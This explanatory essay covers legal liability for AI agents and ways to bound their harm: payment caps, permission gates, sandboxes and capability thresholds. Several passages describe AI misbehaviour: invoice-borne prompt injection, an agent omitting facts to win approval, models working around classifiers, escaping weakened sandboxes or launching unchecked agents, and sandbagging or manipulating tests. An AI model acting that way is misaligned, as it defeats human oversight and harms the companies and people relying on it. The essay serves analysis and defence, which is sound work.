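For Selbst, the problem is identifying what the user should have done differently. A careful doctor will use a tool that is right more often than doctors are. If she cannot tell which of its recommendations are wrong, no amount of care would have prevented the injury, and negligence law does not require the impossible. Courts then have to hold her liable for every such error or for none. Selbst thinks they are unlikely to choose the first, so patients injured by these errors would regularly go uncompensated. Reed and colleagues cite him for the claim that most AI errors may be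 unforeseeable, but he argues more narrowly that the errors are foreseeable in general and only the individual error is impossible to spot in time.

Agents weaken some of the reassuring parts of this analysis. Selbst relied on a person to stop absurd actions, but nobody reviews the accounts-payable agent's payments before they leave the bank. He also expected the kind of harm to become harder to foresee if AI became "more multifunctional and autonomous". An agent that only pays invoices can make wrong payments, but one with general control of a computer could delete records, sign contracts or attack another company's systems. Selbst noted the paradox that once people know a system could do almost anything, courts may treat almost anything it does as foreseeable.

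*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) examines US negligence law and AI agents that injure people. Developers may argue that they could not have foreseen a harm because the chain of events behind it was new or obscure. Abungu thinks that accepting this argument would put responsibility in the wrong place. Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how abstractly a court describes what happened. Few people would foresee that white text on page three of a pump invoice would lead an agent to write to an old database program, but almost anyone in accounting would foresee that a fraudster might trick the agent into paying the wrong account. Abungu wants courts to use clear categories that favour injured people when deciding whether a duty exists, and to examine the facts in detail only when deciding breach and causation.

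With this approach, the injured person can establish a duty, but a court must still decide whether the company was careless. It can do so without asking whether the company should have predicted the payment. For example, it could ask why the agent was able to pay a new account when the bank offers a way to prevent that. Rane suggests similar questions for courts, including whether unpredictable behaviour could lead to serious harm in that setting and whether a person can override the system.

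Negligence law may be of little help with purely financial harm, because US courts often refuse such claims. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes extending the duty of care to economic and emotional injuries when an AI model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. This duty could cover an agent that defrauds a supplier, but probably not one that misreads an invoice.

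### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. Many of the provider's duties depend on the system's intended purpose, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* defines as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

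The Act also requires providers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse". White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) criticises this term for depending on an intended purpose without explaining whose intention counts. The Act's definition of intended purpose seems to settle that point, since it refers to the provider. But agents can also do harm when nobody has misused them. If the manufacturer tells its agent to pay invoices and the agent pays for two missing pumps, the manufacturer has used it as intended. The provider would have had to list this payment among the foreseeable risks of normal use. For an agent sold to handle "office work", the list would have to cover almost anything that happens in an office.

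Article 9 is the Act's version of the risk cycle. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers must identify "known and reasonably foreseeable" risks, adopt measures against them, and evaluate further risks that appear in data collected after release. Before release, they must test the system against metrics and probability thresholds they set in advance.

These rules cover only risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce, and they allow some risk to remain if it is acceptable, so they do not require perfect prediction. A provider could set a limit of three serious errors in 10,000 invoices and support it with 10,000 test runs free of serious errors, provided that the test invoices resembled the real ones. But it has to run the test before it knows what its customers' invoices look like, which tools they will connect and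 what other software they use. The risks to consider include those from interaction between the system and its environment, according to a passage in the Act's introduction reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The provider can test only the environments it knows about, and a customer may later create a new one by connecting the agent to the payroll system.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and generally keep its logs for at least six months. They must also make sure that input data is relevant and representative, as far as they control it, but the manufacturer has little control over what suppliers send to its mailbox.

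If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Reed and colleagues regard this duty as absolute, whereas they regard most of the duties in Article 26 as duties of care. Evidence that something is wrong triggers the duty, so the deployer does not have to predict what the system will do. But the evidence may arrive after the agent has acted, and an agent can make many payments before anyone sees the first bad one.

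### What applies now

Articles 9 and 26 do not apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows an official EU standard can presume its system complies with the matching parts of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. The bans on certain practices and the rules for developers of general-purpose models already applied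 before 2 August 2026, when most of the Act's other provisions took effect and enforcement began.

Agents that companies install before the new dates may escape the high-risk rules for longer. The rules will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after they begin to apply, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Replacing the model inside an agent could alter its behaviour considerably, so whether the rules cover that agent may depend on whether regulators treat the replacement as a significant design change. The Omnibus includes "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the organisations that assess high-risk systems, but this adds no duties for the agents.

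The accounts-payable agent would probably fall outside these rules even in 2028. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists critical infrastructure, education, recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification among the high-risk uses, but not paying a company's suppliers.

Under the EU AI Act, anyone who modifies the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives the example of an employee who uses Microsoft's Copilot assistant to screen job applicants after Microsoft has forbidden that use. An agent might start screening applicants without any employee deciding that it should. For example, an agent told to clear a shared mailbox might find job applications there and rank them for the personnel department. The company would then have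 a recruitment tool that it never chose to create, and it is unclear whether the company would have "modified" the agent's purpose.

### Duties to achieve an outcome

Some rules avoid these difficulties by requiring a result. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, an organisation that decides why and how to process personal data must do so lawfully and fairly, and must be able to show that it complies. Invoices from self-employed suppliers contain names, addresses and bank details, so the manufacturer has these duties. If its agent emails one plumber's bank details to another, the manufacturer cannot blame the agent. Reed and colleagues reason that choosing to use an agent is a decision about how to process the data.

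One example is the Dutch tax authority, whose automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority's efforts to recover money from them did serious and lasting damage. It argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the fault lay with a poorly understood AI model. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this defence, because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its results is responsible for them.

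The system scored people rather than choosing its own steps as an agent does, but the reasoning applies at least as well to agents. If an organisation cannot excuse itself by saying that nobody understood the model, it probably cannot do so by saying that nobody predicted what the model would do. The case also shows the limit of such a duty, which settled who was responsible only after thousands of people had suffered.

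In practice, the duty is less strict than it looks. Regulators publish guidance on how to comply, and often state or imply in their enforcement policies that a company which followed it will only have to put things right for the future. The guidance is mostly about risk management, which can reduce failures but not eliminate them, so regulators find it hard to justify a severe penalty for an isolated failure. Reed and colleagues conclude that the duty becomes something like "due diligence", stricter than reasonable care but well short of absolute.

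A company's forecast of the risk can still affect how it is treated. Suppose two manufacturers' agents leak the same bank details, and only one of the companies had assessed the risk and limited who its agent could email. Both have broken the rule, but the one that took these precautions can expect milder treatment. It had to identify the risk beforehand, but it did not have to predict when or how the leak would happen. Limiting the addresses an agent can write to also prevents leaks that nobody has thought of.

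### Strict liability

Under strict liability, whoever creates a risk pays for the harm it causes, however careful they were. Many countries apply this rule to blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals. Applying it to the errors that worried Selbst would ensure that injured people receive compensation. Companies would also gain no liability advantage from staying ignorant of an agent's faults, because a company that had never looked for them would pay as much as one that had.

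Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, points out that foreseeability matters in strict liability too. Courts generally limit strict liability to the kinds of harm that make an activity dangerous. A tiger's owner must pay if it mauls a visitor, but perhaps not if the visitor trips over it while it sleeps. Courts would have to draw a similar line for agents. It is much easier to identify misdirected payments as a typical danger of a payments agent than to predict a particular payment, but the typical dangers of a general-purpose agent are harder to identify.

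A company facing strict liability will probably want insurance, and the insurer needs to estimate how often the agent fails. The manufacturer processes about 50,000 invoices a year. Its test runs produced no failures and gave an upper bound of 3 in 10,000, which would mean 15 failures a year. The true rate could also be 1 in 100,000, or one failure every two years. If each failure cost someone else $22,800, the yearly bill would be $342,000 at the higher rate and $11,400 at the lower one. Strict liability determines who pays but does not narrow that range. An insurer with many similar customers could narrow it over time using their claims, without explaining the errors.

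Contract law already imposes duties like this. If the agent sends the pump supplier's $22,800 to a fraudster, the manufacturer will usually still owe the supplier the money, even if nobody could have foreseen the mistake. Reed and colleagues also mention a model law on automated contracts from UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law. It would hold a company to the transactions its system makes unless the other party knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. The manufacturer would probably be bound if its agent agreed by email to pay $610 a pump, but probably not if the agent agreed to pay $60,000 a pump.

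### Answering for employees

Employers have long been liable for people whose behaviour they can't fully predict. If a clerk carelessly injures someone in the course of her work, her employer usually has to pay, even if it chose and trained her well. Selbst lists this rule, called vicarious liability, among the "pockets of strict liability" within negligence law. The law might be able to treat AI agents similarly, even if no one can yet predict what they will do.

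An employer's liability for an employee's acts does not automatically extend to the acts of an AI agent. It normally requires the employee to have done something legally wrong, and an agent is not a person who can owe anyone a duty. Courts or legislators would have to decide what counts as a wrong by an agent. Reed and colleagues suggest a workable standard for now, which is that an agent should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. If the dispute were over an invoice that an agent had paid, a court could ask experienced accounts clerks whether they would have paid it.

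Reed and colleagues nevertheless consider agents less predictable than employees. An agent can confuse correlation with cause, its tolerance for risk may differ from the company's in ways that are hard to detect, and it cannot reliably explain its decisions. Employees also give false explanations, but a clerk has a job and a reputation to lose, and a manager can question her about what she saw and compare her answers with those of her colleagues.

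AI agents can also make the same mistake in many places at once. A fraudster targeting a thousand companies has to fool a different clerk at each one, and some clerks will phone the supplier to check. If those companies all use the same agent, a PDF that fools it at one company may fool it at all of them at about the same time. Vicarious liability developed for separate mistakes by individual people, whose losses an employer or its insurer can usually absorb.

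Employers limit what their clerks can do, as well as trying to predict how they will behave. A company may let a clerk approve payments of up to $5,000 on her own, require a second signature above that, and have someone else edit the supplier register. These limits apply whether she is honest, careless or corrupt, so the company does not have to know in advance which she will be.

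## The argument for limiting authority instead of forecasting behaviour

The reasoning behind a clerk's payment limit, applied to an AI agent, goes as follows:

1. Serious harm from an agent passes through an action on something outside the model, such as a payment, an email or a deleted file.
2. People can list those actions and put a gate in front of each one.
3. The gate holds whatever the model decides.
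4. The worst case therefore cannot exceed what the gate lets through, and nobody has to forecast what the agent will do.

Safety engineers use the term "safety case" for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls an argument based on limiting authority a "control argument". Such an argument allows for a system that could do serious harm and relies on restrictions to prevent it, whereas an "intrinsic argument" relies on the model's own limits or training. The paper's example of a control argument also assumes that nobody will modify the system to lift the restrictions or steal the model. A thief who ran the model on another computer would face no gate. The manufacturer can leave preventing theft to the developer, but the manufacturer's own IT staff could lift a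 restriction.

### The worst-case bound

Let *R* again be the set of everything the agent can bring about by taking its permitted actions in any order and any number of times, and let *H*(*x*) be the harm done by outcome *x*. Whatever the agent does, the result lies in *R*, so the harm cannot exceed the largest value of *H* in *R*. The largest value of *H* in the larger set *B* is also an upper limit on the harm, though it may be higher. Neither limit depends on how probable any outcome is.

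Suppose the manufacturer pays its smaller European suppliers from a euro account, and the bank lets the agent make at most 20 payments a day of up to €500 each. The agent can then pay out at most €10,000 a day, whether it misreads invoices, follows a fraudster's hidden instructions or picks amounts at random. If the bank capped only the size of each payment, an agent making one payment a second could send out €43.2 million in a day, provided the account held that much.

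The possible loss depends on how the cap is applied and how often someone checks the account. If the cap resets at midnight, the agent can make 20 payments just before and 20 just after, and so send out €20,000 within minutes. If the company runs three copies of the agent and the bank counts each one separately, the daily ceiling is €30,000. If nobody checks the account over a four-day holiday weekend, a single agent can lose €40,000.

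The cap also blocks legitimate payments. The manufacturer receives about 200 invoices a day, so even if they were all small, the agent could pay only a tenth of them. Allowing 200 payments a day would raise the ceiling to €100,000, and an invoice as large as the one for the pumps would still go to a clerk.

The worst outcome must be calculated separately for each kind of harm. The payment cap does not limit what the agent can do by email, where the worst outcome is much harder to quantify. An insurer also needs a failure rate, which a cap does not provide. A cap of €10,000 a day over 250 working days shows only that the most the agent could lose through payments in a year is €2.5 million.

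### Harm without a tool

An AI system can cause harm through advice alone, as when a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. Suppose an accounts department withdraws its AI agent's permission to make payments and has it write recommendations for a clerk instead. After reading a fraudster's invoice, the agent recommends changing a supplier's bank details, and the clerk edits the register. Money meant for the supplier then goes to the fraudster under the clerk's permissions.

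The Forrester research post *Does Your 'Agent Governance' End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* describes a case that is harder to spot. An agent must refer its choice of supplier to a procurement manager. It tells him that its preferred supplier has the lowest unit cost, the fastest delivery and an existing relationship with the company, but omits a pending lawsuit and a failed quality audit. The manager reasonably approves, and a gate that checks only for his approval will let the purchase through.

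*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) advises organisations to allow for the possibility that highly capable systems will manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more permissions.

One way to defend the first premise is to include the people who act on the advice when working out *R*. If the bank rejects any new account until someone has phoned the supplier, that rule limits the clerk as well as the agent. This is better than counting advice as an action and putting a gate in front of it, because the gate would have to detect misleading paragraphs and would be as fallible as the model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, favours separating a system's reasoning from the execution of its recommendations, but adds that the benefit depends partly on whether reviewers can assess what the system proposes. Including people in *R* does little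 for medical advice to the public, because nobody controls what the readers do next.

### Actions that nobody can list

A payment tool takes a supplier number, an amount and a date, and a gate can check all three. A tool that runs code is harder to check, because the single action "run this program" covers anything a program can do on that machine. OpenCode's planning mode, which still allowed typed commands, failed for this reason. Control of a whole computer is even harder to check. The gate may receive only a request to click at a certain point on the screen, and the same click could close a window or confirm a transfer.

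The company can still list the places where the agent's actions take effect. It could run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks the agent can reach. If the sandbox connects only to the bank's payment service, and the bank enforces the caps, the company doesn't need to know what programs the agent writes inside it. This works much less well for an agent that needs the open web, where every site is another place its actions can take effect.

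Another approach works backwards from the harm. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (2026) takes the wrong answers to a test question, works out which permissions a system would need to act on them, and removes those that the right answer does not require. In its example, the system handles documents in which each line should carry a secrecy marking, and is subject to two restrictions, one of which forbids it to write summaries that draw on unmarked lines. Together, the restrictions prevent the system from marking too much as top secret and from leaking secrets to people without clearance, but still let it do the task correctly. The method covers only the wrong answers that someone thought to include in the test.

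### Faults in the gate

Like other software, gates have mistakes in them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports several sandbox misconfigurations that the company's models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. The company found no case in which a model had broken through the boundary of its own sandbox tooling. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rare ones in which it started other agents with the checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish its user's task. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a sandbox flaw to read files it should not have reached, which Anthropic rated low in severity.

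These cases weaken the third premise, because whether a faulty gate stops a model depends partly on the model. A weak model may never find a flaw that a stronger one finds in minutes. The bank's payment cap is safer in this respect than a sandbox on the company's own computers, since the agent has no access to the bank's software. Even so, the loss is guaranteed to stay within €10,000 a day only if the cap works, and someone has to estimate how likely that is.

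### Permitted actions in combination

A gate can also work correctly and still let harm through. In another of Forrester's examples, company policy caps each transaction at $1,000. An agent that has to pay $5,000 makes five transfers of $1,000, and every one passes. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still have the authority to approve someone else's access to it. Each permission looks harmless to a reviewer who considers it separately.

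Timing can cause the same problem. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) says exact permission checks provide a guarantee at the boundary they govern, but notes that a permitted action may rest on outdated evidence. The agent might be allowed to pay for 40 pumps because the goods receipt showed 40 that morning, even though the warehouse has since corrected it to 38.

The bound still holds in these examples because *R* includes every combination of permitted actions, but calculating *R* by treating each action separately gives the wrong result. The daily cap works because it applies to the total, so the agent gains nothing by splitting a payment.

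### The claim that behavioural controls fail structurally

If the four premises hold, outside limits are useful. In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026) goes further, arguing that behavioural controls, such as training a model to refuse or filtering what it writes, have a structural defect that no improvement can remove. He compares what a system can do with what its rules cover. He calls rules about things the system cannot do "theater", and sees risk in anything the system can do that the rules don't cover.

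One example is an agent that can send email, query a database and browse the web. A filter checks its outgoing email for sensitive information. The agent instead leaks the information by putting it in a web address and opening that address in its browser, which nobody checks. The filter also searches subject lines for credit card numbers, although the agent has no access to any.

McCann proposes letting programs perform any calculation but giving them no way to act directly. They can only send requests in a fixed format to a single component, which carries out or refuses each one. An agent's language model already works this way, since it only produces text, but the separation disappears once the agent has a tool that can run code with direct access to other systems.

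McCann's case against behavioural controls rests mainly on Rice's theorem, from which he concludes that they can only approximate. But the theorem concerns verdicts on whole programs, and neither a filter that examines one email at a time nor McCann's own gate has to reach one. The gate can be exact because it checks whether an agent has permission to send email, while the filter must judge whether an email is harmful, which has no exact answer. McCann recognises that filters avoid the theorem by checking single outputs, and attributes their failures instead to the fact that nobody can formally define "harmful" or "private" for ordinary language. That is a good reason to expect mistakes, but it does not show whether a filter will miss one bad email in three or one in a billion.

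He also argues that small gaps in monitoring add up. If a monitor covers 99% of the routes by which an agent can act, the chance that at least one action escapes it is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, after 100 actions, and 99.996% after 1,000. The arithmetic assumes that each action independently has a 1% chance of taking an unwatched route, but the accounts-payable agent might never use those routes in ordinary work, and might use one every time once a fraudster has found it. Most unwatched actions would also be harmless, so 63% is a poor estimate of the chance of a violation.

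McCann contrasts this with a gate that makes violations impossible, however many actions the agent takes. He guarantees that no action can bypass the gate, and a computer has checked the 454 theorems behind that guarantee. In the browser example, the request to open the web address would reach the gate, but if the policy allows browsing without restriction, the gate will allow the request and the information will leave. To prevent this, someone has to think of a rule about which sites the agent may visit or what an address may contain. McCann himself says that a system with a bad policy will faithfully carry it out. The theorems also describe a model of the system, and a real installation can differ from it, for instance if an employee leaves a bank password where the agent's code can read it.

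The paper therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its subtitle, *Why Behavioral AI Governance Fails Structurally*. A sound gate on the only route to an action can guarantee that the action will never happen, which behavioural controls cannot do. McCann accepts that several behavioural layers together can be "safe enough for many deployments", and whether they are safe enough for a particular job has to be measured.

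### Misconduct in a weakened sandbox

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The newer models could also have got out, so the fall reflects a weaker tendency to do so.

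*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Anthropic's test in more detail. Siren gives a model a routine task in an insecure sandbox and places something outside that would help it finish. The test includes 26 kinds of flawed sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews. The instructions may stress urgency, but they never tell the model to leave the sandbox or authorise it to use anything outside. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds the first to protect real systems.

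Siren measures reaching outside the sandbox separately from misaligned use, which means using what is there without reasonable authorisation. Misaligned use fell from 25.8% for Mythos 5 to 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and to between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. These newest models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, a range also reported in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026). When Anthropic simulated one of its cybersecurity incidents, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also acted harmfully much less often than Mythos 5, but still at rates the company called concerning.

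These results are strong evidence that behavioural controls are useful. A manufacturer whose sandbox has an undiscovered flaw is much better off with Mythos 5.2 than with Mythos 5. The models also reached outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often when they were told what kind of sandbox they were in, what was off limits, and that they should stop and report when they lacked access. Anthropic then combined these instructions with a tool for reporting flaws and an automatic check on each action before it ran, and misaligned use fell to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the five other models. By the rule of three, even a perfect record in 1,700 independent scenarios would leave an upper bound of about 0.18% on the rate of misaligned use, and that bound would apply only to scenarios like those in the test.

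The rates cannot serve as forecasts for an accounts department. Anthropic built the scenarios to be tempting and ran the models without the safeguards in its products, and it warns against reading the results as real-world risks. It says of another search for failures that differences between models may partly reflect scenarios tailored to the models the researchers were using at the time. Mythos 5.2 may also have behaved better because it recognised a test. Anthropic thinks that training on boundaries may have helped the newer models improve, but it has not fully established the cause, so nobody can assume that the next model will behave as well.

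A lower misuse rate also does not reduce the worst-case loss. Suppose every misuse of the manufacturer's euro account cost the full €10,000. In scenarios like those in the first test, replacing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.2 would reduce the average loss per scenario from €3,900 to €310, but the largest loss would still be €10,000. Keeping Mythos 5 and lowering the daily cap to €800 would give almost the same average loss and limit the largest loss to €800. However, the agent could then make only one €500 payment a day, while Mythos 5.2 under the existing cap could still make 20.

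### What the argument requires

The company first needs a list of the actions the agent can take, including what other programs will do in response to the agent's messages. The gate should refuse anything that is not on the list. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends tying permissions to the current task instead of to the agent's permanent identity, and requiring explicit authorisation for any increase. The company should review the list whenever someone adds a tool or changes a program that the agent can reach, because either change may alter the worst case.

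The agent must have no way to skip the checks. The gate should hold the bank password, and the agent should be unable to change the gate's settings or start a copy of itself that runs without the checks. The agent should not write its own rules either. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) states the principle that the agent "operates within the policy; it does not author it." Speed is a weak reason to allow a bypass, since in McCann's small timing test an operation took a median of 0.23 milliseconds with the checks and 0.24 without them. A check that has to look up a goods receipt will take longer.

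Each action also needs a record of which agent took it, with which permission and on whose behalf. If five agents share one bank login, the bank cannot apply a separate cap to each, and the company cannot tell which one to stop. *Accountable partial understanding* adds that when agents delegate to one another, people must be able to follow the chain of authority back to a person. McCann recommends that the gate itself write the record as it acts, because a separate log can miss events.

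Someone must be able to revoke the agent's permissions quickly, because the payment cap only limits the loss for one day. The total loss depends on how many days pass before someone notices and withdraws access. Stopping the agent's software is not enough if its password still works or payments it has already scheduled go ahead.

Finally, the company needs a way to recover. A bank may be able to recall a mistaken transfer, and a backup can restore an edited supplier register, so the lasting loss may be smaller than the bound. But nobody can recall a list of suppliers' bank details once the agent has emailed it to a stranger, so irreversible actions like this need the tightest limits.

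## Limiting what a model is able to do

Limits on permissions restrict only what a model can do in the systems they cover. A payment cap or sandbox can't stop an unsupervised reader from following a model's instructions for making a biological weapon. AI developers therefore also try to limit a model's capabilities. They test for dangerous capabilities before release, and they may try to keep a model from acquiring them or offer them only to some users.

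### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of a dangerous ability at which a developer has promised to act. The developer names the ability, such as helping people make biological weapons, and tests whether the model has reached a set level of it. A level is needed because almost any model has some relevant knowledge, such as what a virus is. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes a test in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with the model and some without. If 5% succeed without the model and 40% succeed with it, the model helps substantially.

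The test has to bring out the best the model can do, which researchers call elicitation. Testers give the model tools, time and repeated attempts. They may also use a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, because a model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out.

Finally, the developer decides what the result requires it to do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability could open new ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack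 on such targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI had to apply the Critical level in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached it. The company slowed Astra's development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused internal work on the model that lacked the stronger security controls, SecurityBrief Asia reported, and some training stopped for two weeks, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold. Two days later it released GPT-6 Astra to the public with stronger protections, described in its *Safety overview* (2026).

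The release came less than four weeks after the first warning. The framework allows OpenAI to release a Critical model once it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and OpenAI's own leaders decide when it has. They also had little written guidance. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical thresholds. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework again.

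### How Anthropic's framework differs

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also starts from dangerous abilities, but attaches different promises to them.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities covered | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons; making new ones; sabotage by AI systems with extensive access; automated research |
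| Levels | High and Critical | One threshold for each ability |
| Consequence | Safeguards before deployment, and for Critical models during development too | Measures the company plans to take whatever its competitors do, plus stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry |
| Final decision | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, with board approval in some cases |

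The wording of Anthropic's first policy, published in 2023, was stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Now, if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it promises to delay its own until it has a strong argument that the model is safe.

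A threshold may therefore not stop a release when several companies are about equally advanced, which is also when they are under the most pressure to release. Anthropic's reasoning about competitors may be right, but it makes the limit on a model depend on a prediction about other companies.

Neither framework defines its levels exactly. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers for no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was probably part of the reason. It says it cannot yet specify which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's definition of Critical is easier to test, though people can disagree about what counts as "many" systems or a "hardened" one.

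### The inability argument

If a model stays below a capability threshold, its developer can argue that the model will not do in use what it cannot do even when testers push it to. This is called an inability argument. The chance that a request leads to harm is the chance that the model tries to do the harmful thing, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. The chance that it tries is hard to forecast, but no forecast is needed if the chance of success is zero, because the chance of harm is then also zero.

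In its policy, Anthropic applies this reasoning to the risk that an AI system sabotages the company using it. When that risk first becomes plausible, the policy allows a simple safety case that relies "heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the case will probably need restrictions on the model, monitoring, and evidence about how the model tends to behave.

Tests can rarely show that a model's chance of success is zero. Suppose a model fails in 100 attempts to break into a test system. By the rule of three, its true success rate could be as high as 3%. Even at a rate of 0.5%, it would fail all 100 attempts about 61% of the time. An attacker who made 1,000 attempts at that rate would be almost certain to succeed at least once. Failure at an early, easy step is stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability than failure at the last of ten steps, which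 a small improvement could let it complete.

The argument also depends on testers trying at least as hard to draw out a model's abilities as anyone will later. Jain and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, and that a little more training can revive abilities that seemed to have gone. A tester who only asks questions could wrongly conclude that the model lacks these abilities. Tests can also overstate what a model knows. On a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in a capability update for the evaluation group METR, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

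A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could follow instructions to fail questions about dangerous subjects while answering ordinary ones normally. Because the models were told to do this, the experiment shows that selective failure is possible, not that models choose it. But many models now recognise tests, and Anthropic warns in its policy that models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". If that happens, testers can no longer tell from a failed test whether a model is unable to do something or just won't do it in front of them, and the developer again has to predict how the model will behave.

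Even an accurate test shows only what a model can do with the tools it had at the time. Suppose a developer finds that a model cannot break into a company network using a plain command line. If a customer later connects it to a security scanner and a database of known flaws, the same model may succeed. An argument that a model is unable to do something should therefore state which tools the testers supplied, and the test should be repeated when users can add stronger ones.

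Other abilities are useful for both attack and defence. A bank's security staff and a thief both want to find unknown flaws in the bank's software, and a model would do much the same work for either. OpenAI chose to keep this ability in Astra and control how people use it, so it could no longer argue that the model was unable to help an attacker and had to rely on evidence about its behaviour. The National CIO Review reports that Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in tests that tried to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but if each rewording of a request had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts would not be independent, and OpenAI could close the account after the first few.

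### Training compute as a legal proxy

Testing every model for dangerous abilities is slow, and lawmakers need a simple way to decide which models to regulate. They have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate this number before training starts, and a model cannot change it by deliberately underperforming on tests.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must assess and reduce those risks, although it can contest the classification. The European Commission can also designate models below this threshold. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It would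 take 10,000 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, about nine and a half months to reach 10^26 operations.

Compute is a good proxy for danger only if dangerous abilities take a lot of it. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that cast doubt on whether they do. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new performance records. Those models fall below California's threshold, though they may be above the EU's.

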